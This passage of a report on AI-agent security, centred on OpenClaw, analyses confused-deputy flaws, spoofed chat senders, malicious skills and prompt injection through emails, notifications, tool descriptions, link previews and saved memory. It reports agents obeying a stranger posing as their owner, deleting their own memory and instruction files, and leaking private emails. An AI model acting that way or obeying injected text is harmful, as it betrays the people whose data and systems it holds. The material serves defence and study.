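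Under Hardy's scheme, each request would carry the sender's own rights. The bookkeeper has no rights to the repository, so the software could not make the change. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for agents for this reason and predicts that agents "will proliferate confusable deputies at superhuman rates". Semgrep sells code-checking tools, but the prediction is plausible because every agent that serves several people with one set of credentials is a potential confused deputy. Capabilities would help less against a customer's email, because the assistant reads it while working for a developer and can use the developer's rights.

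Google's Dialogflow CX, a service for building customer support chatbots, had a flaw of this kind until early 2025. Some developers had permission only to edit a chatbot's webhooks, which are its calls to outside systems. They could make those calls with the service's own access token, which had much broader permissions. According to VulDB, this extended their access from a single agent to the entire project.

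### The 470 advisories

Most of what researchers know about where such flaws occur comes from a study of OpenClaw by Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University. They collected 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 and sorted them by component. For representative flaws, they also compared the code before and after the fix. The advisories came in three waves: 73 by 16 February, another 150 by the end of February, and 247 from March onwards.

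Suwansathit and colleagues' classification has two axes, which list ten places where an attacker can interact with the system and six stages of an attack, from getting in to doing damage. Five of the stages come from ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The sixth, which they added, is context manipulation, in which an attacker gets the model to act by changing what it reads, without running any code. Together, the axes show what each component can and can't prevent. The command policy, which decides which shell commands may run, matters only at the last two stages, escalation and damage. By then an attacker may already have influenced the model.

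| Component | What it controls | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Which programs may connect and what they may request | 121 | 26% |
| Channel adapters | Which senders may give orders | 119 | 25% |
| Command policy | Which shell commands may run | 77 | 16% |
| Tool dispatch | How the model's requests become actions | 69 | 15% |
| Container boundary | What sandboxed code can reach | 39 | 8% |
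| Plugins and skills | Which add-ons the agent loads | 28 | 6% |
| All others | The context window, the host computer, the model provider and messages between agents | 17 | 4% |

The gateway had the most advisories, with 121, of which 54 were high or critical in severity. The container boundary had only 39, but a similar share of them, 16, were high or critical.

These counts partly reflect where people looked. OpenClaw has 15 channel adapters, so one misunderstanding can produce a dozen advisories. The advisories include leaks and crashes as well as escalations. The explanations of causes are less well supported than the totals, because much of the detailed analysis uses a set of 190 advisories from February. The close reading of the channel adapters covers 35 advisories, while the April total is 119. The later flaws may well have the same causes, but the study doesn't establish that.

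The main finding is that each component enforced trust by its own rules. The developers of each adapter chose their own way to recognise an authorised sender, and in 13 of the advisories they relied on a name that the sender could change. In the gateway, any program with permission to have commands run could also rewrite the list of commands that needed approval. The fix stopped programs from changing the list through that route. The software also stored messages from one agent session to another as though a person had typed them. OpenClaw now labels such messages with their origin.

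Each of these decisions seemed reasonable to someone working on that component alone. Suwansathit and colleagues show that three flaws, none rated critical, together gave an attacker complete control of the owner's computer because no single check covered the request from beginning to end. Fixing one check also left the same mistake in other components. They propose running every request through a single policy check that takes into account who started it. A mistake in that check would affect every request, but maintainers would have one piece of code to audit instead of dozens. The check would also depend on the software keeping an accurate record of who started each request.

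### When the check and the action differ

OpenClaw's command filter checked the text of each command against an allowlist, but the text doesn't always show what a command will do. The shell may join or replace parts of it first, some programs exist mainly to start other programs, and the same option can be spelled several ways. Researchers found three ways to write a command that looked permitted but did something else. The developers fixed them separately between 22 and 24 February, and one fix required a new module.

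Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that the filter interpret a command as the shell would and refuse anything it can't interpret, rather than use a longer list of forbidden text. A simpler option is to start the permitted program directly with its arguments, so that no shell reinterprets them. Cyera later found a similar gap (CVE-2026-44115), in which the filter accepted a command as safe but the shell inserted secret values, such as API keys, when the command ran.

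OpenClaw's sandbox had a more basic problem. It used Docker containers, which are reasonably well isolated by default, but OpenClaw passed on whatever settings it received without checking whether they removed that isolation. The fix added 691 lines of code and deleted six, which suggests that almost no checking existed before. The new code blocks a list of sensitive locations on the host computer. This is safer than having no list, but the list could fall out of date, as OpenClaw's list of protected gateway settings did.

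Two more of the flaws Cyera found were in OpenShell, another sandbox that OpenClaw can use. The software checked that a file's location was inside the sandbox and then opened the file. Between the two steps, an attacker could make the same location lead outside the sandbox. One flaw (CVE-2026-44113) allowed reading outside the sandbox, and the other (CVE-2026-44112) allowed writing. The general remedy is to check and use the file in a single operation. The maintainers fixed both flaws in April.

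The severity of these flaws is uncertain. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Flaws* (2026) lists two scores out of 10 for the writing flaw, 9.6 (critical) and 6.3 (medium). Cyera emphasised the higher score and the number of OpenClaw servers reachable from the internet, which it estimated for May at about 65,000 using one search engine for connected devices and about 180,000 using another. Even an accurate count would be little help in judging the flaws' severity, because an attacker first had to get code running inside the sandbox or a program with a valid token onto the machine. An attacker could do this through a malicious plugin, even on a computer that no stranger could reach directly.

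By late summer, the security consultancy Trail of Bits had reviewed OpenClaw through Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with OpenAI. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the project's announcement, the review confirmed 24 flaws: two high severity, 16 medium and six low. The reviewers searched for flaws with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and human experts checked the results. OpenClaw fixed everything that needed action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

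Finding no critical flaws is a much better result than the spring's record, though the two aren't directly comparable. The spring advisories came from many people over ten weeks, while Trail of Bits normally assigns one engineer to each project in the programme for one week. It lists 2,055 issues across 72 projects, or about 29 each, so 24 flaws is not unusual. That average is only a rough guide, because the projects vary in size and a listed issue may be less serious than a confirmed vulnerability.

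The audit found recurring causes similar to those in the Texas A&M study. One was that permissions got lost between the steps of a longer request. Suppose a guest in the dental firm's Slack asks for a report, and the assistant gives part of the work to a second agent. If the second agent is told only that the request came from the assistant, it may apply the assistant's permissions and include data that the guest isn't allowed to see.

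Another cause was that the software used several internal names for the same resource. A rule that blocks a customer database by its title may never apply if another part of the program refers to that database by number. The reviewers also found cases where the software checked one resource or action and then used a different one. The Docker Sandboxes flaw was also of this type.

Because agents' tasks can run for hours, they worsen the old problem of work continuing under permissions that a person should no longer have. If a developer leaves the firm at noon, a task she started at eleven may still be running that evening with her permissions. Checking access only at the start would let it finish. OpenClaw concluded from the audit that permissions should be checked again during a task, so that withdrawing someone's access also affects work already under way.

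### Orders hidden in links

Before version 2026.1.29, OpenClaw's control page accepted a gateway address included in the link that opened it and immediately connected to that gateway, sending the owner's stored token. An attacker who got the owner to click a prepared link could have received the token. This flaw (CVE-2026-25253) is a privilege escalation as well as a leak, because anyone who presents the token gets the owner's powers over the agent. The fix made the page ask the owner before connecting to a new gateway.

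Suwansathit and colleagues describe a related fault in which the agent's tools accepted any gateway address the model supplied. The developers restricted the tools to an allowlist of the machine's own addresses and any remote gateway the owner has configured. A confirmation prompt would have been less suitable because the model can make many such requests when nobody is watching.

OpenAI had a similar flaw in its agent builder, which companies use to create ChatGPT agents for their staff. The security company Zenity found that a link to ChatGPT could include instructions that the builder would carry out as soon as an employee clicked. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes how the builder could then create a new agent, connect it to the employee's email and other accounts, and turn off its approval prompts. The builder was a confused deputy because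 it had access to those accounts that the attacker lacked.

The attack worked only on employees who were logged in, could use the builder and had already connected at least one service, according to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*. Because the connection already existed, ChatGPT did not ask for consent again. Such lasting consent is a weakness because an employee who once let ChatGPT read her mail had in effect also let any agent in her name read it, including one she didn't know about.

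Zenity, which sells protection for agents, reported the flaw on 4 June 2026. OpenAI fixed it within four days by removing the part of the link that carried instructions, which prevents new attacks of this kind. An agent already created this way could have kept running because it no longer needed the link, so a company would have had to review its existing agents to be sure it had none. Zenity calls such an agent an "insider", which is apt in that it would have had the employee's access but followed someone else's instructions.

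Google took much longer to fix a flaw in Dialogflow CX that let a developer with permission to edit one chatbot take over others. Developers could add their own Python code to a chatbot, and Google ran that code in an environment shared by all such chatbots in the same customer project. SecurityWeek reports that the environment let this code change a file that controlled how everyone's code ran. The security company Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. According to Varonis, Google released a first update in April 2026 and fully resolved the problem in June.

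The attacker could then have read customers' conversations and sent them messages as the chatbot, such as a request to re-enter a password. The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026) notes that the attacker needed editing rights on at least one chatbot in the project. That limits the threat to dishonest employees and outsiders who had taken over a developer's account. The flaw would have mattered most to companies that had a trivial chatbot and a sensitive one in the same project and assumed that someone with editing rights on only the first could not affect the second.

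Neither Varonis nor Google knew of any real attack, but this is weak reassurance because Varonis also described the attack as "virtually undetectable". Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) reports that Google said customers needed to take no action, while Varonis wrote that both companies recommended checking past changes to chatbots for anything suspicious. Both can be true because customers did not have to do anything to get the fix, but the fix could not show whether someone had already used the flaw.

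### Malicious skills

An attacker who persuades an agent's owner to install a malicious skill doesn't have to find a flaw in the agent. OpenClaw puts a skill's instructions into the context window with the same authority as the owner's. Suwansathit and colleagues found no boundary between a skill and the agent's other powers, and no check that the skill's files were those the publisher released. If the dental software firm installs a skill for formatting invoices, the skill's text can direct the model to use the support mailbox, the repository and the shell, because the agent has access to all three even though the skill needs none of them.

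A skill called yahoofinance, published on OpenClaw's skill registry ClawHub, did this with very little code. It was presented as a tool for looking up share prices that needed an extra program to work. That program was malware hosted elsewhere, so a scan of the skill's own files would have found no harmful code. The model passed the installation instructions on to the owner, who had good reason to think the agent was reporting an ordinary requirement. If the owner followed them, the malware ran outside OpenClaw, where the command filter had no effect.

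In this attack the person did what the agent might have refused or been unable to do. Limiting the agent's commands would not have been enough, because the skill exploited the owner's trust in the agent as well as the agent's access.

Suwansathit and colleagues recommend reviewing skills before publication, signing them, and marking their text so that the model can tell it from the owner's instructions. Signing would prevent anyone from altering a good skill on its way to the user, but it would not have stopped yahoofinance, because the publisher could have signed it. Review is more promising but takes a lot of work. In a single month this spring, OpenClaw's team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub, around 460 of which were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic scanner had wrongly flagged. A less strict scanner would lead to fewer appeals but probably let through more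 malware. Zenity also reported finding dozens of malicious skills that had evaded detection.

### Harm within granted permissions

OpenClaw's maintainers and outside researchers disagree about whether harm counts as a vulnerability when the agent had permission for everything it did. In the blog post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger defends the project's rule that everyone who can use an agent shares its powers, and says that OpenClaw is built for one trusted person per agent. "That is the design, not a hidden auth bug", he writes. By the same reasoning, anyone who can change OpenClaw's configuration folder is effectively a trusted operator, as the security company Penligent notes.

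The maintainers have practical reasons for limiting what counts as a vulnerability. Between 10 January and 30 April they received 1,309 reports, published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports marked critical, they closed 95. Some reports claimed little more than that an agent designed to run commands could run them. Treating those as vulnerabilities would make the real ones harder to find, and no patch could fix them without removing the feature. However, the figures don't show how often the maintainers were right to reject a report.

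Steinberger's main example is *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He objects that they disabled the guardrails, gave the agents broad shell access, used no sandbox, and then presented the results as normal. The objection about guardrails is fair if the researchers disabled protections that users would have had. The objection about the sandbox is weaker, because OpenClaw itself ran commands outside a sandbox by default at the time. Even in version 2.0, the new sandbox for untrusted code is off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), another AI-written summary, in this case of an article in The Register.

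Researchers focus more on what happens when permitted parts work together. At Tymshare, the compiler and the operating system both worked as designed, and the billing records were still lost. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that securing agents depends mainly on designing a coherent trust model, and that finding and patching individual flaws won't be enough. On this view, the advice to give each trusted person a separate agent leaves owners with a design problem to solve. Many won't solve it, because part of the appeal of an assistant in Slack is that the whole team can use it.

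In practice, the maintainers accept a report when the reported behavior breaks a rule they have written down. For example, Snyk's database of software flaws lists OpenClaw's failure to protect gateway settings from the model. The attack relied on prompt injection, but OpenClaw had promised to protect those settings. This standard is clear and gives developers something to repair, but it also means a project can have fewer accepted vulnerabilities by promising less.

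OpenClaw 2.0 now lets several people share a session with one agent and can give them different permissions based on their roles. If the dental software firm gives its bookkeeper a role that excludes code changes and the assistant changes the code for her anyway, that is a vulnerability by the maintainers' standard. If the firm hasn't assigned roles, the maintainers would not treat the same behavior as a vulnerability to patch.

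## Chat apps and the question of who may give orders

Roles and permissions only work if the software can identify who sent each request. When people give orders through Slack or Telegram, the software gets the sender's identity from the channel adapter.

People use "attack through chat" for two different failures. The first is obeying the wrong sender, as when a guest in the dental software firm's Slack tells the assistant to change the product's code and it does. The second is prompt injection, as when a developer asks the assistant to summarise a discussion and it acts on a sentence the guest wrote there. The first is an ordinary authorisation flaw with a known fix, because software can check the sender's account number against a list of permitted accounts and get the same answer every time.

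GCVE's *GHSA-QM77-8QJP-4VCM* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of flaws, describes one in OpenClaw before version 2026.4.2. An outsider on Slack could not start the agent, but the model still received the outsider's earlier messages when an authorised colleague replied in the same thread.

### How an adapter decides whether to accept a message

When a developer posts an order, a well-designed adapter takes four steps before it passes the message to the gateway.

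1. It checks that the request came from the chat platform. Many platforms deliver messages to a public web address, and anyone who finds the address can send requests there too. The platform therefore uses a secret that it shares with the adapter to calculate a signature for each request. The adapter repeats the calculation and refuses the request if the results differ.
2. It reads the platform's identifier for the sender, usually a number or code that stays with the account permanently.
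3. It looks for that identifier on the allowlist.
4. It determines what the sender may do. Some people may only talk to the agent, while others may also use commands that control it.

Following Slack's set-up guide for OpenClaw, owners put the signing secret in the program's settings. The secret needs the same protection as an API key, because anyone who stole it could sign forged messages. An adapter can avoid relying on signatures by fetching new messages directly from the platform, as OpenClaw's Telegram adapter does by default.

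### An allowlist entry for "alice"

Suppose the dental software firm used Nextcloud Talk, an open-source chat program, and the firm's owner put a developer's account ID, "alice", on the allowlist. Each message comes with the sender's permanent ID and a display name, which users can change. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw's adapter first compared the ID with the allowlist and, if it didn't match, tried the display name. A guest who changed his display name to "alice" could have given the assistant orders without the developer's password or any special permission.

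The developers fixed the flaw by removing the comparison of display names. The function that checks the allowlist no longer receives the display name, and any code that still expects a match by name now causes an error when developers check the program. The flaw had survived several releases despite the developers' tests of this code, which confirmed that matching by name worked but not that it was safe.

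The Telegram adapter had a similar flaw, made worse because Telegram users can give up a username and somebody else can then claim it. An allowlist entry that was correct when the owner wrote it could later admit a stranger. Removing usernames alone would have locked out people whom owners had listed that way, so the developers also wrote a repair tool. It looks up the account number for each username through Telegram and puts the number on the allowlist instead. If somebody else has already claimed a username, the tool will record the new holder's number.

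| Platform | What can change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Nextcloud Talk | Display name | Account ID |
| Telegram | Username | Account number |
| Discord | Display name | User ID |
| Google Chat | Email address | Google's internal identifier for the account |

Leaving this comparison to the model is risky. In a Discord experiment reported in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a researcher changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. In a channel where the agent had already refused the researcher's requests, it detected that the user ID was the same and refused again. In a new private channel, where it had no record of that exchange, it accepted the name as proof of ownership. It then deleted its memory and instruction files and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

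Steinberger's complaint that the study ran without guardrails helps explain why the damage was so great, but not why the agent mistook a stranger for its owner. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's standing instructions, which would at least let the model compare it with the sender's. A check in the software would be more reliable, but an allowlist alone would not have been enough, because the experiment required that outsiders could talk to the agents. The software would also have had to reserve actions such as deleting files for the owner's user ID.

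### Forged requests

Users can't change their account numbers, but anyone can write an allowed number into a forged request. The allowlist is therefore only as reliable as the check that the request came from the platform.

GitLab's advisory database describes several adapters that skipped this check in certain set-ups. If an owner had Telegram deliver messages to a public address but hadn't set a secret, OpenClaw accepted requests without verifying them, so a stranger could pose as someone on the allowlist. The adapter for Telnyx, a telephone service, accepted unsigned requests if the owner hadn't entered the key for checking them. The adapter for BlueBubbles, which relays iMessages, trusted any request that came from its own machine. A reverse proxy could make visitors from the internet look local, as with the exposed gateways that Jamieson O'Reilly found.

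These flaws affected only some owners, because Telegram's public-address mode is off by default and the Telnyx and BlueBubbles adapters are optional. Those owners had little reason to suspect a problem, since genuine messages arrived as usual. For Twilio, another telephone service, the developers had deliberately included an option to skip the check for people using a particular free relay. The documentation called this option "less secure", which Suwansathit and colleagues consider too mild because it let in requests from anyone. The fixes for these flaws generally made verification compulsory.

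The researchers' February snapshot included 35 advisories about channel adapters. Thirteen were allowlist bypasses that relied on names that can be changed, and ten were failures to verify requests. The other twelve involved leaks or unsafe content, such as an adapter that wrote Telegram tokens to a log. This breakdown does not cover the later adapter advisories that brought the total to 119 by April.

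The *OpenClaw Security Report* (2026), by the security company CertiK, counts more than 60 allowlist bypasses across over 20 chat platforms up to 18 March. CertiK seems to use a broader definition, because it includes missing verification among the causes, so its total doesn't show that name-matching flaws rose from 13 to 60 within weeks.

### Permission to talk and permission to command

The owner of an OpenClaw agent can use an "open" setting to let everyone in a Slack workspace send it direct messages. That shouldn't let everyone run its privileged slash commands, which are typed orders that begin with a slash. But before version 2026.2.14, the software let anyone who could message the agent under this setting run them, according to OSV's *GHSA-v773-r54f-q32w* (2026). The fix applied the allowlist and group checks that the software already used elsewhere.

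The severity of this flaw is debatable. The project's advisory rated it 4.8 out of 10, or medium. According to the change history in NVD's *CVE-2026-28392* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, the security company VulnCheck first rated the potential harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, but a day later kept only the integrity rating. For the dental software firm, the severity would have depended mostly on who else was in the workspace. If the firm had invited customers or freelancers as guests, they might have been able to run commands meant for the owner.

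Settings that owners leave blank can cause a similar problem. NVD's *CVE-2026-34506* describes how OpenClaw's Microsoft Teams adapter treated an empty list of permitted senders as permission for everyone in an approved channel. An empty list could reasonably mean either "no restrictions" or "nobody yet". Treating it as "nobody" is safer because people who are wrongly blocked will soon complain, whereas an owner who accidentally admits everyone may never find out.

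Even one chat app gives people many ways to reach an agent, and the developers have to check the sender on each of them. VulnCheck's *Sender Authorization Bypass in Slack System Event Handlers* describes a missing check on the notices Slack sends when someone edits or deletes a message. GitLab's *GHSA-x2ff-j5c2-ggpr* (2026) describes another missing check, on Slack's buttons and forms, that let unauthorised members of a workspace add text to a session already under way. NVD's *CVE-2026-41348* records a related fault on Discord, where slash commands ignored the owner's list of permitted group chats.

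More of these flaws were disclosed in the autumn. A CVE record published on 26 September, reproduced in OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026), reported that OpenClaw had failed to enforce the allowlist in Slack's group direct messages, and rated the flaw 8.7 out of 10. If a developer at the dental software firm had started a group message with the assistant and a freelance designer to discuss a logo, the designer could have told the assistant to search the support mailbox, despite not being on the allowlist.

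Owners can bar an agent from reading certain channels, such as one where managers discuss salaries. Another record from the same day, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100582* (2026), reports that the adapters for Teams, Feishu, Matrix and Google Chat did not apply this restriction when a request named a channel directly. Someone with limited rights, or an attacker who had influenced the model, could therefore use the agent to read an excluded channel. The record rates the flaw at 7.1 and notes that its practical effect depends on the permissions of the agent's own account in the chat app. If that account had no access to the salary channel, the agent could not have read it.

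OpenClaw fixed both flaws in version 2026.8.1. OffSeq also lists records published that day for missing or incorrect authorisation in the Discord, LINE and voice-call adapters. When the developers fixed the flaws found in February, they evidently did not find all the similar mistakes elsewhere.

### Why separate adapters had the same flaw

Developers wrote each adapter separately, following the conventions of its chat app. Readable names were convenient because an owner can type "alice" from memory but has to look up a nine-digit number. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the platforms' documentation explained which identifiers were permanent. Getting this right required no new technology, and most of the fixes they examined only removed code.

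They recommend one shared function that every adapter must use to check identities, and another for verifying requests. They argue that the identity function would have prevented all 13 allowlist bypasses, which seems plausible because all 13 came from the same choice. Someone would still have to specify the permanent identifier for each new chat app, but this step would come up every time, and a reviewer would know where to check it. Developers could also run every adapter through the same tests, including one that changes a sender's display name and confirms that the agent still refuses the order.

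A shared identity function can't help if a developer forgets to call it, so the check might have been missing from Slack's group direct messages even if the function were perfect. A stronger design would have the gateway refuse any message without proof of a completed check. If a developer then forgot the check for a new type of message, the feature would not work, and someone would notice the mistake before an attacker did.

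### One agent, several people

Even when software can reliably identify who sent a message in a group chat, it must also decide whose permissions to use. OpenClaw's maintainers avoid the problem by designing for one trusted person per agent. According to OpenClaw's documentation, owners should set up separate gateways and credentials, and ideally separate computers, for people who don't trust each other. Keeping each person's conversation separate helps privacy, according to OpenClaw's security guide, but doesn't give each person separate permissions.

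Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, uses a set of credentials that an administrator chooses for a whole workspace or a private channel, according to *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* by the security company Tenable. It uses those credentials for everyone there, whatever their individual rights. This is easy to understand and audit, but it makes channel membership a form of access control. An employee who invites a freelancer to discuss one project may also be letting the freelancer use every service connected to that channel.

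An agent could instead use the rights of whoever is asking, as under Hardy's scheme, but everyone in a group chat can read the reply. If a developer with the right to see a customer's error report asks for it in a channel that includes a guest, the guest can read it too, without having that right. The strictest solution would limit the agent to rights that everyone in the channel has, but it might then be able to do almost nothing whenever a guest was present. A more practical compromise is to give the agent little access in mixed channels and more in private ones, provided that somebody reviews who belongs to each.

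Without such limits in the software, the model has to decide whose requests to carry out. Shapira and colleagues found that agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners, unless the request looked obviously suspicious. When a researcher claimed to be short of time, one agent provided a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher, and then the text of nine of them. Another agent revealed its owner's private email address while refusing to arrange a meeting with him. The study was designed to find failures rather than measure how often they happen, and newer models may judge better. But even a careful model would often have to guess, because it may not know what the owner has agreed with each person.

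Group conversations can also make it unclear whose request the agent is carrying out. Suppose the bookkeeper and a guest both suggest changes to the firm's invoices, and a developer who has read only the bookkeeper's message tells the assistant to "do everything above". The order comes from an authorised account, so it passes every identity check, but the assistant will also make the changes the guest suggested.

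## Messages that carry instructions: prompt injection through chat apps

A developer at the dental software firm asks the assistant to summarise yesterday's support emails. The request is clear and comes from an authorised account. But to carry it out, the assistant has to read emails from people who have no right to give it instructions, and any of those emails may contain instructions.

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, someone talking to the agent tries to override the instructions of its developer or owner. In an indirect injection, someone with no access to the agent writes text that it later reads while working for somebody else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate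 hides a sentence in a CV that tells the system to approve it. The model may follow that sentence even though the recruiter asked only for a score.

A correct sender check can stop strangers from attempting a direct injection by blocking their messages to the agent, but it doesn't prevent an indirect one, because it doesn't apply to what the agent reads afterwards. The firm can't extend its allowlist to email senders, since a support mailbox exists to receive messages from strangers. Even in a Slack channel limited to colleagues, the check would accept a message in which a colleague had pasted a customer's complaint.

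### The comparison with SQL injection

Programmers have had a similar problem with databases, many of which take commands in a language called SQL. Early websites often built these commands by inserting a visitor's text into a prepared line of SQL, so a visitor who typed the right characters into a search box could add their own commands. Parameterised queries prevent this attack, known as SQL injection. The program marks where the visitor's text belongs and supplies the text separately, so the database can't run any of it as a command.

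David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that both can be fixed in the same way. A database handles commands and values differently, so its developers could enforce the separation. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C thinks prompt injection will quite likely never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection. A developer who expects such a fix may install a product that claims to provide it and stop worrying.

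In the blog post, David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers could fix Hardy's compiler, which was also a confused deputy, by making each user supply the right to access the file they named. With a model, according to David C, developers can only make confusion less likely and limit the damage it can do. Ordinary software around the model can still block an action no matter what the model has read, and David C recommends relying on such safeguards more than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

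David C dates the peak of SQL injection to around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected themselves. Better defaults made these attacks rare, but only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now connecting models to their systems in much the same way, but prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query that they could adopt later.

### How outsiders' text gets in

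The simplest entry point is the body of a message. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test in which researchers connected Cursor, a coding program with a built-in agent, to WhatsApp through MCP. An attacker needed only the user's phone number. The agent read the attacker's message when it listed recent chats, and it later leaked the user's contacts. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent this, because the agent reads messages after the user's software has decrypted them.

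The researchers had to adapt their text to the format in which the agent received the chats, and they compared this with what early SQL attackers did. The analogy describes the attacker's job quite well, even if it misleads developers about the remedy. No patch can close this entry point without stopping the agent from reading messages, which is what the user installed it to do.

Phone notifications extend the problem to almost every messaging app. Google's assistant Gemini can read out notifications on Android phones, and a message's sender chooses much of the notification text. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that messages from WhatsApp, Slack, SMS and other apps could change what Gemini told the user and cause it to use other tools, such as smart home controls. An attacker could also make Gemini announce a fake message from one of the user's real contacts. People often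 listen to notifications while driving, when they can't easily check the screen.

Google had already strengthened Gemini after the security company SafeBreach carried out similar attacks through calendar invitations. SafeBreach inferred that the new check compared Gemini's last question with the user's answer to see whether the user had agreed to an action. But an attacker's injected text could influence the question, so a user could answer "yes" without knowing what Gemini had asked, and the check would accept that answer as consent.

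SafeBreach reported the flaw on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that it had stopped the attacks by improving its content classifier, a program that looks for malicious text. According to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, the researchers found no evidence of real attacks. The fix was quick to distribute because the classifier runs on Google's servers. However, notifications still enter the same context window as the user's requests, so a new attack could work if the classifier doesn't recognise its wording.

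Some software also gives outsiders' text more authority than necessary. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24764 Detail*, OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.2 could add a Slack channel's topic and description to the system prompt, which holds the owner's standing instructions. Anyone who could edit the topic could write text that the model was likely to give more weight than an ordinary message. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24764*, an entry in a Croatian database of flaws, lists the fixed version as 2026.2.3 and the severity as 3.7 out of 10. The low score is reasonable because the flaw made injection easier but didn't ensure that it would work. The flaw was also avoidable, since an agent rarely needs a channel's topic and never needs to treat it as an order from the owner.

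Agents also trust tool descriptions. An agent that uses MCP learns what each tool does from a description written by the tool's publisher. In Invariant Labs' other test, the publisher offered a harmless tool, waited for the user to approve it and then changed its description. The new description altered how the agent used WhatsApp, and the user's message history leaked through WhatsApp itself. The agent never had to run the malicious tool, so a sandbox around that tool would not have prevented the leak.

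Invariant Labs found it easier to attack through a tool's description than through a message. It suggested that models may give less weight to a tool's results than to its description, partly because developers train them to rank sources of instructions.

The cause resembles that of the Docker Sandboxes flaw, in which a developer's approval stayed in force after a kit's publisher changed what it covered. PolicyLayer, which sells controls for MCP, recommends that users fix the exact version of each tool, and that agent software show the full description at installation and ask for approval again if it changes. Users can fix the version of a tool that runs on their own computer, but not of one that runs on its publisher's server. Protection then depends on the agent software detecting the change and the user reading the new description.

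### Link previews

Injected text can cause a leak only if the agent has a way to send data out. Email and chat messages are obvious ways, and an owner may decide not to let the agent send them to strangers. Link previews are easier to overlook. When someone posts a link in Slack or Telegram, the app fetches the page to show its title and picture. If injected text gets the agent to post a link to the attacker's site with private data in the address, the app's request delivers that data to the attacker even if nobody clicks the link.

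PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw's default Telegram setup was exposed in this way. Owners could fix it by turning off previews in one setting. The agent's sandbox may not block the request, because the chat platform can send it without using the connection that the sandbox controls. A credential broker would not detect it either.

The danger of link previews was public before OpenClaw existed. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, credited the security researcher Johann Rehberger with pointing out that programs posting to Slack can turn off previews for their links. Later, Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* described the same flaw in a Slack connector from Anthropic. Previews could send data to an outside server even if the owner let the agent post only in a private channel. Anthropic no longer maintains the connector.

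Users lose very little when link previews are off, so off would be a better default for any agent that reads outsiders' text. The link itself remains, however, and a user who trusts the agent may click on it.

### Saved memory

An injected instruction normally stops having an effect when the conversation ends, but saved memory can preserve it. Many assistants store facts about a user and add them to the context window in later conversations, where the model is likely to treat them as reliable.

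In one SafeBreach test, Gemini saved a false name for the user. In another, it scheduled a task to read the user's recent messages every evening. SafeBreach's earlier attacks through calendar invitations had achieved neither, apparently because Google protected memory and scheduled tasks more strictly than other features. The new attacks succeeded because the user seemed to have agreed to these actions. Gemini's memory applies across the user's Google account, so text that arrived in a phone notification could also affect Gemini on a laptop or a smart speaker.

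An assistant's memory makes it harder to clean up after an attack. If the dental software firm finds and deletes a malicious email, any note the assistant saved after reading it will remain. The assistant may act on that note weeks later, in a conversation that contains no email, and an investigator would see only a memory that looked like the firm's own. Software can make the attack easier to trace by recording the source of each memory. It can also refuse to save anything from a conversation in which the assistant has read outsiders' text, but this would block many useful memories, such as a customer's preferred name.

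### How often injection succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition held by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. In it, 464 people competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts against 13 models across 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker had to make the assistant mark an email about an important contract deadline as read. Most scenarios also required the agent's final reply to show no sign of the attack, because the reply is often all that a user reads.

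About 3% of the attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time when the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or home automation, which are closest to a chat assistant's work, compared with 2.5% for coding. Several companies whose models were tested also helped design or sponsor the competition, but competitors saw the models under random names, so they couldn't easily favour or target a particular company.

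Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound, because the competitors could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. A stranger who emailed the dental software firm would know much less. But the competition's scoring also lowered the rates. The total includes beginners' attempts and experiments that nobody submitted for judging, and an attack usually failed if the agent's reply revealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate. A skilled attacker who didn't care about being noticed could have succeeded more often than the published rates suggest.

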